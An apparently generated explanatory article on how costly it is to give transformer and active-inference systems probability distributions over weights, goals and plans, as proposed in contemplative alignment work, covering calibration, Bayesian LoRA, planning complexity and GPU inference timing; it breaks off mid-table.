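# The cost of Bayesian uncertainty in transformer models and its place in alignment

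## What is a point estimate, and what would a distribution replace?

Some proposals for AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act on the aims people intend, would represent a model's beliefs and goals as probability distributions instead of single fixed values. The usual objection is that such a model would be slower and more expensive to train and use.

A forecaster who predicts "21 degrees" for tomorrow gives a point estimate, a single fixed value, while one who predicts "most likely 21, almost certainly between 17 and 25" gives something closer to a distribution. In *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) call for AI architectures built on "distributions rather than point estimates", as part of a design that draws on Buddhist thought. Most of what researchers know about what this change requires comes from Bayesian deep learning, an older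 field that puts distributions on a neural network's internal numbers.

Maximum likelihood learning, which ordinarily fits one value to each of a network's parameters, scales to large networks and datasets, but Bayesian inference does not, according to *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024). Miani (2026) explains in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* that learning a distribution over the parameters usually takes more computation than learning one setting of them, and that this overhead keeps Bayesian methods out of wide use. But *BayesDLL* (2023), which presents a software library for Bayesian neural networks, calls this worry "a sort of prejudice". Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!* that drawing samples from the distribution now takes about as long as ordinary training, once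 the sampler has a good starting point. They concede that current uses typically involve only millions of parameters, while large language models have billions.

### Weights and the forward pass

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) describes in pseudocode.

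A transformer receives text as tokens, which are common words or word fragments such as "ing" and "pre". For each token, the network looks up a vector (a list of numbers) in a table of weights and adds another vector that marks the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers based mainly on attention. In each attention layer, three weight matrices turn the token vectors into queries, keys and values. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much the other token's value contributes to the result. After the last layer, one more matrix produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax exponentiates these scores and divides each result by their total, which gives positive numbers that add up to one.

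One such run from input to output is a forward pass, and its product is a probability for every possible next token. To write a sentence, the system picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

An ordinary transformer already outputs a distribution over tokens. After "The capital of Australia is", it might give 80% to "Canberra" and 12% to "Sydney", and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. But it has no distribution over its weights. Each weight is a single number that stays the same on every run, so the same input yields the same probabilities each time, apart from rounding in the hardware. The randomness in a chatbot's replies comes from sampling tokens after the network has computed their probabilities.

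Training produces those fixed numbers by adjusting the weights step by step so that the network gives a higher probability to the text in its training data. When training stops, each weight has one value, and together these values are called the maximum likelihood estimate. A common variant adds weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which amounts to a mild prior belief that weights are small. The result is called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Although MAP uses a prior, it is still a point estimate because it keeps only the single most probable setting of the weights. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of ways to put distributions into language models, uses both point estimates as baselines for the Bayesian methods.

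The weakness of using a single setting of the weights shows up on inputs far from the training data. Miani gives the example of a network that sorts pictures into cats and dogs. If it is shown a pizza, it will still return an answer, perhaps very confidently. Its probabilities are calculated as if these particular weights were the right ones, so they don't reflect how many other settings would have fitted the training pictures equally well.

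### Bayes' rule for weights

The Bayesian alternative is to keep all the settings and weigh them. Write w for a complete setting of the weights and D for the training data. Before training, a prior p(w) states how plausible each setting is. In practice this is usually a plain bell curve around zero for every weight. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the distribution over settings once the data have had their say:

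p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The term p(D | w) is the probability of the data under setting w, which ordinary training is meant to increase. The denominator p(D) is the probability of the data averaged over every setting the prior allows, and it makes the posterior add up to one.

To answer a question x, a Bayesian network takes the prediction of each setting and averages them in proportion to their posterior probability:

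p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

This is model averaging. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argue for it in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, contrasting it with relying on a single hypothesis. They add that relying on one is harmless when the posterior has a sharp peak and the predictions hardly vary among the parameter settings near it, because averaging then gives almost exactly the same result as the best single setting.

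How often that happens matters for the cost objection, because computing a distribution is wasteful if it changes no predictions. Samplawski and colleagues adapted an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to Winogrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank commonsense puzzles, using training sets that ranged from 160 to 10,234 puzzles. With few puzzles, the Bayesian methods gave better uncertainty estimates than the point estimates did. As the training set grew, all the methods converged to similar performance, as one would expect if the data had narrowed the posterior.

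Neither formula can be computed directly. The integrals have one dimension for each weight, which makes it infeasible to evaluate them over a grid of values. Even with only two trial values per weight, a network of one billion weights has 2 to the power of one billion combinations, a number about 301 million digits long, and each combination would need its own pass over the whole training set. There is also no general algebraic solution, because a deep network's output depends on its weights in a complicated, nonlinear way. Miani computes an exact posterior by treating the network as a linear function of its weights, under Bayesian assumptions described in the thesis as "arguably extreme".

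What can be done is to draw a limited number of settings, S of them, and average over those:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) · [ p(y | x, w₁) + p(y | x, w₂) + … + p(y | x, w_S) ]

The draws do not require p(D). A Markov chain moves from one weight setting to the next by comparing the product p(D | w) p(w) at the two settings, and the unknown denominator cancels. Sommer and Rügamer favour this method. Variational inference instead fits a simple distribution, such as an independent bell curve for each weight, as closely as it can to the posterior and draws from that. The simple distribution loses detail but is easier to handle as networks grow. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) reports that measured training time grew almost in proportion to the number of weights for variational inference and more than proportionally for Markov chains.

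Averaging over more draws, S, gives a more accurate estimate. Suppose half of the posterior gives 95% to "yes" on some question and the other half gives 5%. The true average is 50%, so any single setting is off by 45 percentage points. The typical error falls to about 14 points with ten independent draws and to 4.5 with a hundred. The number of weights does not affect this calculation. The main difficulty in a large network is getting draws that represent the whole posterior, since a sampling chain that moves slowly produces nearly identical settings. Each draw also needs its own forward pass, which is one source of the extra computation.

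### Two kinds of uncertainty

Averaging is only half of what a set of draws offers. The spread among them carries information that no single network can give.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more data, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the thing itself and would remain. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) follows this standard division. Suppose a model is asked whether a fair coin will land heads and whether an obscure medieval town had a mint, which the training data barely mention. Suppose also that its posterior has just two weight settings, equally probable. Both settings give "yes" a 50% probability for the coin, but for the town one gives 95% and the other 5%.

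The average is 50% in both cases, and someone who sees only the average cannot tell the questions apart. The difference appears in the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For probabilities p it is the sum of −p log₂ p, which comes to 1 bit for an even split between two answers and 0 for certainty. The epistemic part is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions:

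| Question | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Average | Entropy of the average | Average of the entropies | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Obscure town | 95% | 5% | 50% | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |

The last column is the mutual information between the answer and the weights, which is how much one would expect to learn about the answer by finding out which setting of the weights is correct. It is zero for the coin but most of a bit for the town, because there each setting puts nearly all its probability on one answer, and different settings favor different answers.

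It makes sense to look up the town or ask a historian, but no amount of research will settle the toss. Samplawski and colleagues use the disagreement score to decide where to seek more information, choosing the unlabelled examples on which the sampled settings conflict most as the ones worth paying someone to label.

However, the score measures only disagreement among the weight settings. If the training data repeat a popular mistake often enough, every plausible setting will reproduce it, and the disagreement will be close to zero even though the answer is wrong.

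A language model's probabilities reflect uncertainty about wording as well as about facts. After "The capital of Australia is", a model may divide its probability between "Canberra" and "located". Both are acceptable continuations, so the split doesn't show whether the model has the fact right. Eusebi and colleagues call uncertainty over facts epistemic and uncertainty over valid phrasings aleatoric. They test on multiple-choice questions to avoid differences in phrasing. When the only possible answers are A, B, C and D, the probability on the chosen letter can serve as a confidence score. Much of the evidence on Bayesian language models also comes from multiple-choice questions, and it applies less directly to free text.

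### Measuring calibration

One can check a model's probabilities against results, however they were produced. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, when a calibrated model assigns 80% probability to each of many answers, about 80% of them are correct.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, summarizes this in one number. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence (Samplawski and colleagues use 15), finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. If a model gives 90% confidence to each of 100 answers and 70 are right, its ECE is 0.20. The smallest Qwen3 model in the benchmark, with 0.6 billion parameters and ordinary fine-tuning, got 60% of a set of hard school science questions right and had an ECE of 0.36.

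Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer, averaged over the test. Lower is better. A correct answer given 90% probability adds 0.11 to the sum, and one given 1% adds 4.6, so a few confident mistakes can make the score much worse. This makes NLL useful for detecting overconfidence, a familiar side effect of fine-tuning. On one of the smaller Winogrande training sets, Samplawski and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 51% to 76% but worsened NLL from 1.66 to 2.61, because the model was much too confident on the questions it still got wrong.

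Eusebi and colleagues point out that a constant confidence score equal to a model's overall accuracy achieves an ECE of zero but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. In an invented example, two models each answer 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. The first attaches 70% confidence to every answer, which gives it an ECE of 0 and an NLL of 0.61. The second attaches 95% to the answers it gets right and 55% to those it gets wrong, which gives it an ECE of 0.20 and an NLL of 0.28. Anyone who wanted to send the doubtful answers to a human reviewer would choose the second model, despite its worse calibration error. For an alignment proposal that wants a system to defer when a question is beyond its ability, the ordering of answers by confidence may matter more than the exact percentages.

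### Low-rank adapters

Computing a posterior over billions of weights is impractical for most purposes, so much recent work computes one only over a small add-on called a low-rank adapter (LoRA, for low-rank adaptation). Engineers ordinarily use LoRA without a posterior, to fine-tune large models with less compute.

Take one weight matrix W₀ of the trained model, with n rows and d columns. Full fine-tuning would change all n × d entries. LoRA freezes W₀ and trains two thin matrices beside it: A, with r rows and d columns, and B, with n rows and r columns, where r is a small number called the rank. Their product BA has the same shape as W₀, and the layer adds the two results together:

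h = x W₀ᵀ + x (BA)ᵀ

When n and d are both 4,096 and the rank is 8, the frozen matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers and the adapter holds 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. But BA can change the layer's behaviour only along eight directions, however long the training runs.

In ordinary LoRA the entries of A and B are point estimates like any other weights. The Bayesian version, as Samplawski and colleagues set it out, replaces them with a distribution and averages over adapters while W₀ stays fixed:

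p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, W₀, A, B) p(A, B | D) dA dB

This is the earlier integral with far fewer dimensions, and D now stands for the fine-tuning data alone. The distribution therefore covers only what the model might have learned from a few hundred or a few thousand fine-tuning examples. What it learned from the much larger body of text in its original training, including most of its facts and presumably most of its dispositions, remains in W₀ as one number per weight.

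## What would contemplative and active-inference designs keep as distributions?

Bayesian adapters represent uncertainty about a small set of learned weights. Laukkonen and colleagues want a system to be uncertain about its goals and beliefs instead. They most want to avoid a system that gets stuck on one goal and stops responding to the suffering it causes. They compare this to a climber so intent on reaching the summit of Everest that he steps over an injured climber on the way.

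Laukkonen and colleagues propose a design with four principles. Mindfulness would have a system monitor its own processing for unintended subgoals. Non-duality would remove the sharp distinction between its interests and everyone else's, and boundless care would make it treat others' suffering as an error to correct. The fourth principle, emptiness, calls for distributions. It is the Buddhist teaching that nothing has a fixed essence of its own, and for a machine it would mean that every belief and goal is provisional. The system's priors would therefore be "variables rather than constants", so that new evidence could revise even a top-level objective.

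### An exponent on the prior

They express emptiness through variational free energy, a score for how well a belief accounts for an observation without straying too far from the prior. Lower is better. Let s be the thing the system is unsure about, such as which goal its user has, let o be what it observes, and let q(s) be the belief it settles on. Their version adds an exponent, α, to the prior:

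F = ∫ q(s) log [ q(s) / ( p(o | s) p(s)^α ) ] ds

To find the belief with the lowest score, let Z be the integral of p(o | s) p(s)^α over all values of s, and let r(s) be p(o | s) p(s)^α divided by Z, so that r adds up to one. Substituting r into the formula gives

F = ∫ q(s) log [ q(s) / r(s) ] ds − log Z

The integral is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q is from r. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Since Z does not depend on q, the score is lowest when q equals r:

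q(s) ∝ p(o | s) p(s)^α

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". With α = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with α = 0 the prior drops out altogether.

Suppose an assistant thinks its user wants either a report by tonight or a report with no mistakes. It starts out 90% sure that the user wants the report by tonight. The user then asks it to recheck a table. Someone in a hurry would make this request with probability 0.2, and someone who cares most about accuracy would make it with probability 0.8.

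| α | "By tonight", before dividing by Z | "No mistakes", before dividing by Z | Probability of "by tonight" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.180 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.080 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.949 × 0.2 = 0.190 | 0.316 × 0.8 = 0.253 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 1 × 0.2 = 0.200 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.800 | 0.20 |

One request is enough to reverse the assistant's view of which goal is likelier if α is below about 0.63.

The exponent has a stronger effect if the system applies it at every update, with each posterior serving as the next prior. After ten requests of the same kind, ordinary Bayesian updating gives "by tonight" a probability below 1 in 100,000. With α = 0.5 at each step, the probability levels off at 1 in 17, or about 6%, however many more requests arrive. Old evidence also fades, so an observation from ten updates ago keeps only about a thousandth of its original weight. Laukkonen and colleagues argue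 for a similar effect, in which a belief in impermanence would lead a system to expect the world to keep changing, learn faster from the present and let its old conclusions weaken. But what people told the system earlier about their wishes would fade at the same rate, which matters for whether uncertainty about its goals makes a system safer.

They also suggest that a system could learn how far to trust its prior by putting a distribution on the prior's precision. In the example, the assistant might start by giving equal weight to its 90/10 prior and to one that treats the two goals as equally likely. The request to recheck the table has a probability of 0.26 under the first prior and 0.5 under the second, so trust in the 90/10 prior falls from 50% to 34%, and the probability of "by tonight" comes to 37%.

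These formulas are sketches, and the accompanying experiments use prompts and don't test the exponent. Laukkonen and colleagues doubt that a setting imposed from outside would hold up, and would rather the system come to understand for itself that its beliefs are provisional.

### Goals, states, weights and outputs

Each update in the example takes a few arithmetic operations. Updating a list of a thousand goals would take a few thousand operations, while a transformer with 8 billion weights performs billions for every token. The objection that Bayesian uncertainty takes too much computation therefore doesn't apply to this part of the proposal.

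The likelihood, p(o | s), is harder to obtain. A transformer has no list of goals with a probability for each. An engineer could write each candidate goal into a prompt and have the model compute how probable the user's words are under it, which takes one forward pass per goal for every new message. Someone also has to write the list, because any goal missing from it has a prior of zero, which stays zero when raised to any positive power.

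The price of holding distributions depends on what becomes uncertain:

| What is uncertain | Example | What the system has to keep or compute |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Whether the user wants speed or accuracy | One probability per goal, and one likelihood per goal for each observation |
| Hidden states of the world | Whether a door is locked, or what another person knows | One probability per combination of facts, or far fewer if the system treats the facts as independent |
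| Weights | Which settings of the network fit the training data | At least one extra number per weight if each gets its own bell curve, and one forward pass per sampled setting |
| Outputs | Which token comes next | Nothing extra, since softmax already produces the probabilities |

The resources needed to keep a distribution over hidden states range from small to impossible. Thirty yes-or-no facts have 1,073,741,824 combinations, and a full distribution assigns a probability to each. A system that treats the facts as independent needs only thirty numbers, but it loses any connection between them, such as the fact that a locked door makes it likelier that someone is away.

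The free energy for boundless care contains one joint belief over the system's own states, other beings' well-being and the policies the system might follow. If each of these had 100 possible values, the joint belief would have a million entries. Treating the three as independent would cut that to 300, but the belief could no longer represent how someone's well-being depends on which policy the system adopts.

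The proposal's beliefs and goals are in the half of the table that needs fewer computing resources. But in a current language model, whatever corresponds to them is mostly in the weights, apart from what the prompt supplies. To make them uncertain, a designer must either build a separate component that represents them explicitly or make the weights uncertain, and these options need very different amounts of computing resources.

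### Prompts as a substitute

Laukkonen and colleagues use active inference mainly as a language for stating their ideas, and they do not claim that contemplative alignment requires it. They concede that the full architecture still depends on progress in applying active inference to scalable AI systems. The six challenges they discuss include religious controversy and companies calling a product "mindful" for branding, but not the amount of computing their approach would need.

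As a practical compromise, they propose additions to existing language models. One is a prompt that asks the model to reflect on its prior beliefs and where they may be wrong before it answers. Another is to sample several answers to the same question at a higher temperature. Temperature is a number T that divides the network's scores before softmax, which makes each token's probability proportional to p^(1/T), where p is its probability at T = 1. A temperature of 2 therefore flattens token probabilities in the same way that α = 0.5 flattens a prior.

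The exponent weakens the prior before the evidence comes in, while temperature flattens the posterior. In the report example, the assistant's ordinary posterior gives "by tonight" 69%. A temperature of 2 lowers that to 60%, compared with 43% using the exponent. Temperature can make the most likely option less dominant but never changes which option is most likely. Raising the temperature takes no extra compute, though each additional answer takes as much compute to generate as the first.

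Laukkonen and colleagues ran an early test of their prompts on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed. They took 100 requests from AILuminate, a benchmark of prompts that invite harmful answers, and gave the model each request unchanged and in six contemplative versions. GPT-4o then graded the answers from 0 to 100.

| Prompt | Mean score | Gain over standard |
|---|---|---|
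| Standard | 59.4 | |
| Emptiness | 64.7 | +5.2 |
| Prior relaxation | 68.9 | +9.4 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 | +10.0 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 | +11.8 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 | +12.2 |
| All four principles | 74.7 | +15.3 |

Emptiness, the principle behind the call for distributions, produced the smallest gain, which was not significant (p = 0.19). The test treated the scores as independent groups, although every version received the same 100 requests. A paired comparison would probably have been more sensitive, so the result is only weak evidence that the emptiness prompt does nothing.

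Prior relaxation is a structured form of the same idea and did better, but it requires a second call. The model first writes down its possible biases, the harms different answers could cause and the limits of its knowledge, then answers with those notes in its prompt. If the notes are as long as the answer, the model generates twice as much text.

The scores reflect more than safety. Wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance made up 40% of the grade, and acknowledging uncertainty another 10%. The combined prompt explicitly asked for compassion and honesty about uncertainty. In one example, a student asks for help with cheating on a test. The standard answer is a one-line refusal, while the boundless-care answer sympathises and suggests talking to the teacher. Both decline to help, so a higher grade for the second would come from its tone and advice. The test also had no control prompt that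 told the model only to think about possible harm.

In any case, none of the prompts put a distribution into GPT-4o. They changed only the text it had to work from.

### How an active-inference agent picks a plan

An agent that ran on active inference throughout would perceive by adjusting its beliefs to fit what it observes. To act, it would imagine the results of possible sequences of actions and score each sequence, or plan, by its expected free energy. For a plan π, the usual form is

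G(π) = − Σ ( expected utility + expected information gain )

where the sum runs over the future steps of the plan. The utility of an outcome is the logarithm of the probability that the agent's preferences assign to it. Information gain is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between what the agent would believe after seeing the outcome and what it believed before. The agent picks the plan with the lowest G.

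Suppose one plan has an expected utility of −0.5 and would yield 0.1 units of information, while another has an expected utility of −0.8 and would yield 0.6. Their scores are 0.4 and 0.2, and the agent prefers the lower score, so it takes the second plan even though it expects a worse outcome from it. Once the agent has learned all it can from that plan, the information gain falls to zero, the plan's score rises to 0.8, and the agent switches to the first plan. The agent explores while it is uncertain and then stops, without a separate rule for when to explore.

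Only an agent that holds distributions can calculate the second term. For a system with a point estimate, no observation is informative, because its belief cannot change.

An agent's preferences are also a probability distribution, but they do not express doubt. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (Nuijten and Lukashchuk, 2025) describes them as goal priors, which can be proportional to a reward fixed in advance. If an agent assigns 90% to a tidy room, that number measures how strongly it wants the room tidy, not how sure it is that tidiness is the right thing to want. To represent doubt about its preferences, the agent would need another distribution over several possible sets of preferences. This would add little computation, since the agent could predict each outcome once and score it under every set.

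Predicting the outcomes takes the most computation. With 4 possible actions at each step and a horizon of 10 steps, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 plans. Many plans share their first steps, but an agent that simulates those shared steps only once still has to simulate about 1.4 million steps before its first move. At 20 steps there are about 1.1 trillion plans. The count grows even faster if the agent chooses later actions based on what it sees along the way. If each action can have three outcomes, the tree of possible futures has about 62 billion branches after 10 steps.

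Some people who work on active inference also raise the objection about computation. Nuijten and Lukashchuk write that minimising expected free energy is "computationally expensive, limiting scalability".

### Avoiding the full list of plans

Pruning is the simplest remedy. An agent that keeps only the two most promising actions at each step has 1,024 plans to score instead of a million. An agent can also score only a sample of plans. Both methods can miss the best plan, and pruning tends to discard plans that start badly but do well later. The information term reduces this risk somewhat, because an early step that only gathers knowledge still improves a plan's score.

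Message passing removes the list of plans. Once the agent's state after step 5 is known, how it got there doesn't affect what follows, so all the plans that reach the same state can share the rest of the calculation. For each time step, the algorithm keeps a table of beliefs about combinations of state, action and next state, and it passes summaries between neighbouring tables until they are consistent.

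Expected free energy does not fit this scheme directly, because it scores one complete sequence of actions at a time. Nuijten and Lukashchuk start from an objective that De Vries and colleagues proposed in 2025, which turns planning into ordinary variational inference over an altered model. The agent then optimises a belief about all its actions and their results together. They show that the altered objective equals the usual free energy F plus corrections made of entropies, which simplify to

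F − Σ H(x_t | x_{t−1}, u_t) + Σ H(y_t | x_t, θ)

Here x_t is the state at time t, u_t is the action, y_t is the observation, θ is the unknown parameters of the agent's model, and H(a | b) is the uncertainty left about a once b is known. The subtracted term favours actions whose results are hard to predict. The added term penalises situations where observations would be noisy and so reveal little. Together they encourage exploration, as information gain did before.

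They calculate that computing time without message passing grows exponentially with the planning horizon. With message passing, the slowest table to compute takes time proportional to |X|² · |U| · D, where |X| is the number of states, |U| the number of actions and D the dimension of the parameter space. The exploration term adds |Y| · |X| · D, where |Y| is the number of possible observations. With 100 states, 4 actions and D = 1, the slowest table takes about 40,000 operations per time step, and doubling the horizon only doubles the total.

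The number of states then becomes the obstacle. An agent that can face four ways in a room of 10 by 10 squares has 400 possible states, and each step takes 640,000 operations. Adding a key that may lie on any square or be in the agent's hand, and a door that may be open, closed or locked, raises this to 121,200 states and about 59 billion operations per step. Nuijten and Lukashchuk call this quadratic growth limiting even for Minigrid, a collection of small grid-world test environments. They criticise earlier work for measuring computation by the number of variables, which hides how large each variable's table can be.

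To reduce the number of entries, they propose a hierarchy that divides the states into regions. Ten regions of 100 states need about a tenth as many entries as one block of 1,000, plus whatever is needed to link the regions. The division works well if most events have only local effects.

All of this is theory so far. Nuijten and Lukashchuk derive the equations but do not time them on a task, and they do not yet know the functional form of some components the algorithm requires. The method is exact when the graph of variables has no loops, as in a model whose parameters are all known. Unknown parameters that apply at every time step create loops, which make the result approximate. An agent that doubts its own model of the world, as contemplative AI proposes, would therefore get only approximate results.

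### Measured times for a small agent

*AXIOM* (2025) presents an active-inference agent that plays simple video games, and reports how long it takes. The agent has four components and no neural network. The first component sorts the pixels of each frame into objects by colour and position. The second groups the objects into types, so that what the agent learns about one ball applies to every similar ball. The third holds a library of simple motions such as falling, sliding and bouncing. The fourth uses the action taken and the distance to the nearest object to predict which motion comes next and what reward will follow.

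AXIOM holds distributions over the parameters of these components, in a form that it can update with simple arithmetic on running counts and averages. It learns from each frame once, as the frame arrives, without the gradient calculations used to train a neural network. When no part of the model fits a new observation well enough, AXIOM adds one, and every 500 frames it tries to merge redundant parts. In exchange for fast updates, AXIOM treats its beliefs about separate objects, time steps and parameters as independent.

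The agent samples its plans, simulating between 64 and 512 possible futures before each move. For comparison, 512 plans would be one in every 2,048 of the million plans above. Its rivals were two deep reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error with neural networks. BBF learns without a model of the game, while DreamerV3 learns a model and plans with it. All three ran on one A100, a data-centre graphics chip from Nvidia:

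| Agent | Parameters | Time to update the model | Time to plan | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 6.5 million | 135 ms | none | 135 ms |
| DreamerV3 | 420 million | 221 ms | 823 ms | 1,044 ms |
| AXIOM | 0.3 to 1.6 million | 18 ms | 252 to 534 ms | 270 to 552 ms |

AXIOM took two to four times as long per step as BBF, and between a quarter and about half as long as DreamerV3. More than 90% of its time went on planning. Keeping and updating the distributions took 18 milliseconds, less than a seventh of the time BBF needed to update its single-valued weights. Planning with eight times as many simulated futures took only about twice as long.

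These figures do not transfer to a transformer. The computation is fast because the model is small and its mathematical form allows exact shortcuts that a deep network lacks.

The games were also small. All ten were designed to test AXIOM, with single-coloured shapes that move smoothly and seldom interact, and each agent had 10,000 steps per game. At the measured speeds, that takes AXIOM 45 to 92 minutes, BBF about 23 minutes and DreamerV3 just under three hours. The games leave out the long-range planning and visual complexity of the usual benchmarks, and the paper lists Atari games and Minecraft as future work. AXIOM also has a built-in assumption that the world consists of objects with simple motions.

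*AXIOM* reports that its agent's average reward matched or exceeded that of both rivals, BBF and DreamerV3, in every game, but its table of scores shows the agent doing worse than both in Cross and Drive. The agent beat both rivals in six games, some by a wide margin. In Hunt, it averaged 206 points, against 4 for BBF and 6 for DreamerV3. It tied with the better rival in two other games. The short trial also favours a fast learner, since the rivals improved with more steps in games where they had seemed to play at random.

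The researchers then switched off the information-gain term, the part of the score that needs distributions. Average reward was higher without it in eight of the ten games, though several of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. In Cross, average reward rose from −68 to −7. In Bounce, it fell from 27 to 8, so exploration helped there. The researchers explain that the term draws the agent to states that are informative but carry penalties. Over a longer run, the knowledge gained might have made up for those penalties, but within 10,000 steps it usually did not.

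AXIOM keeps distributions over the state of the game and the parameters of its model. Its goal, the game score, was fixed from the start, so these results don't show how an agent with uncertain goals would behave.

### A language model as the world model

AXIOM's model of the world is too simple to represent an office or a conversation. A language model already has much knowledge about such settings. Laukkonen and colleagues give active-inference language models as an example of the architecture they want. These would add a tighter loop between perception and action to today's text predictors.

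In one such hybrid, the language model would predict what happens after each action, while a separate planner would keep the beliefs and score the plans. A model with 8 billion weights is at least 5,000 times the size of AXIOM's, and the planner would have to run it at every simulated step. Simulating 64 futures of 10 steps each takes 640 predictions. If each prediction takes 50 tokens, the system generates 32,000 tokens before acting, or 256,000 with 512 futures. The language model could reduce this by proposing a few sensible plans for the planner to compare. Five plans of 10 steps need only 50 predictions, but the planner would never evaluate a plan the language model didn't propose.

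A hybrid of this kind could represent uncertainty about its user's goals and the state of the world, because the planner keeps those beliefs outside the network. The language model's weights would still be point estimates. If they produced a confident but wrong prediction, the planner would have no alternative weights to compare it with, so its expected information gain would not reflect what the model doesn't know.

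## Where does the extra time and expense arise?

"Slower and more expensive" can refer to training, storage, delay or total computing, which do not rise together. Developers pay for training once, however many people later use the model. Storage is the memory that the distribution occupies. Delay is the time one user waits for a reply. A planner that generates 32,000 tokens before each move could take two and a half minutes or a few seconds on the same chip, depending on how many of those tokens it generates at once. Total computing is all the work a query causes on every machine involved, and it determines spending on hardware and electricity.

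If ten machines each produce one answer at the same time, total computation rises tenfold while the delay barely changes. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), which compares ways of using extra computation on a question, counts generated tokens instead of seconds because seconds depend on the hardware, the batch size and how much of the work runs in parallel.

Özdemir, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Parallelism for Fast and Efficient Bayesian Learning*, explain that variational inference needs more memory and computation during training because the program stores an extra number for each weight, draws several weight settings at every step, and runs the network forward and backward with each one. When they spread the draws over several graphics processors (GPUs), adding GPUs in proportion to the number of draws kept training time nearly constant, though the total computation still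 grew. Using a distribution over only the weights of a small adapter adds much less computation. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, report that training takes about 1.2 times the computing resources needed for an ordinary adapter.

The other three costs depend on what the hardware does when a query arrives.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model first processes the whole prompt in one forward pass, called prefill, and stores the keys and values from every attention layer in the KV cache. It then generates the answer one token at a time, called decoding, using the cache to avoid processing earlier tokens again.

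On every pass, the GPU has to fetch the weights from its main memory to its arithmetic units. It uses each fetched weight for all the tokens of the prompt during prefill, but for only one token during decoding. According to the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), decoding a single text takes one or two arithmetic operations per byte fetched, which leaves most of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Arithmetic therefore usually limits the speed of prefill, and memory traffic limits the speed of decoding.

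Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the time of one decoding step on one GPU, for prompts short enough to ignore the cache:

time per step = max( k·N / M , 2·N·b / C )

Here N is the number of weights, k the bytes per weight, M the memory bandwidth, C the number of operations the chip can do per second, and b the batch size, the number of texts the chip extends at once. The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per weight. The chip can fetch and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long the work takes.

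A model with 8 billion weights of 2 bytes each takes up 16 GB and needs about 16 billion operations per token. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, fetches 3.35 TB per second and can do about 989 trillion operations per second at this precision. Fetching the weights takes 4.8 ms and the arithmetic for one token takes 0.016 ms, so the arithmetic units are idle for more than 99% of the step. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the arithmetic takes 16 ms, longer than the 4.8 ms still needed to fetch the weights.

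Real systems can come close to this estimate. In *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (2026), Qwen3-8B generated 55.1 tokens per second for a single user on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU with a bandwidth of about 1 TB per second. Fetching 16 GB for each token at that rate limits generation to just over 60 tokens per second.

The division between the phases has exceptions. *SPAD* (2025), which proposes separate chips for prefill and decoding, finds that memory speed matters more than arithmetic for very short prompts, such as 64 tokens, and that the reverse is true when decoding large batches. In the example, both changes happen at about 295 tokens, where the arithmetic takes as long as the fetching.

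### Ten answers, ten adapters or ten models

Suppose a user sends a 1,000-token prompt, each answer is 200 tokens long, S is 10, and nobody else is using the GPU.

If the ten answers come from the same weights, the GPU can generate them as one batch. It fetches each weight once and applies it to ten tokens, and the 0.16 ms of arithmetic fits within the time spent fetching. The KV cache takes about 131 kilobytes per token in a model laid out like Meta's Llama 3 8B, so ten texts add 1.4 GB of fetching to each step, and the step takes 5.2 ms instead of 4.8 ms.

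Ten complete sets of weights take up 160 GB, twice the memory of an H100. Weights fetched for one text can't be reused for another, so a step takes 48 ms.

Ten adapters need far less memory, 0.07 GB in the example. Samplawski and colleagues use rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices of each attention layer, which in the example come to 3.4 million parameters, or 6.8 MB, per adapter.

| For one query | Weights stored | Reading the prompt | One decoding step | Whole reply | Operations |
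|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 16 GB | 16 ms | 4.8 ms | 0.98 s | 19 trillion |
| Ten answers, same weights | 16 GB | 16 ms | 5.2 ms | 1.06 s | 48 trillion |
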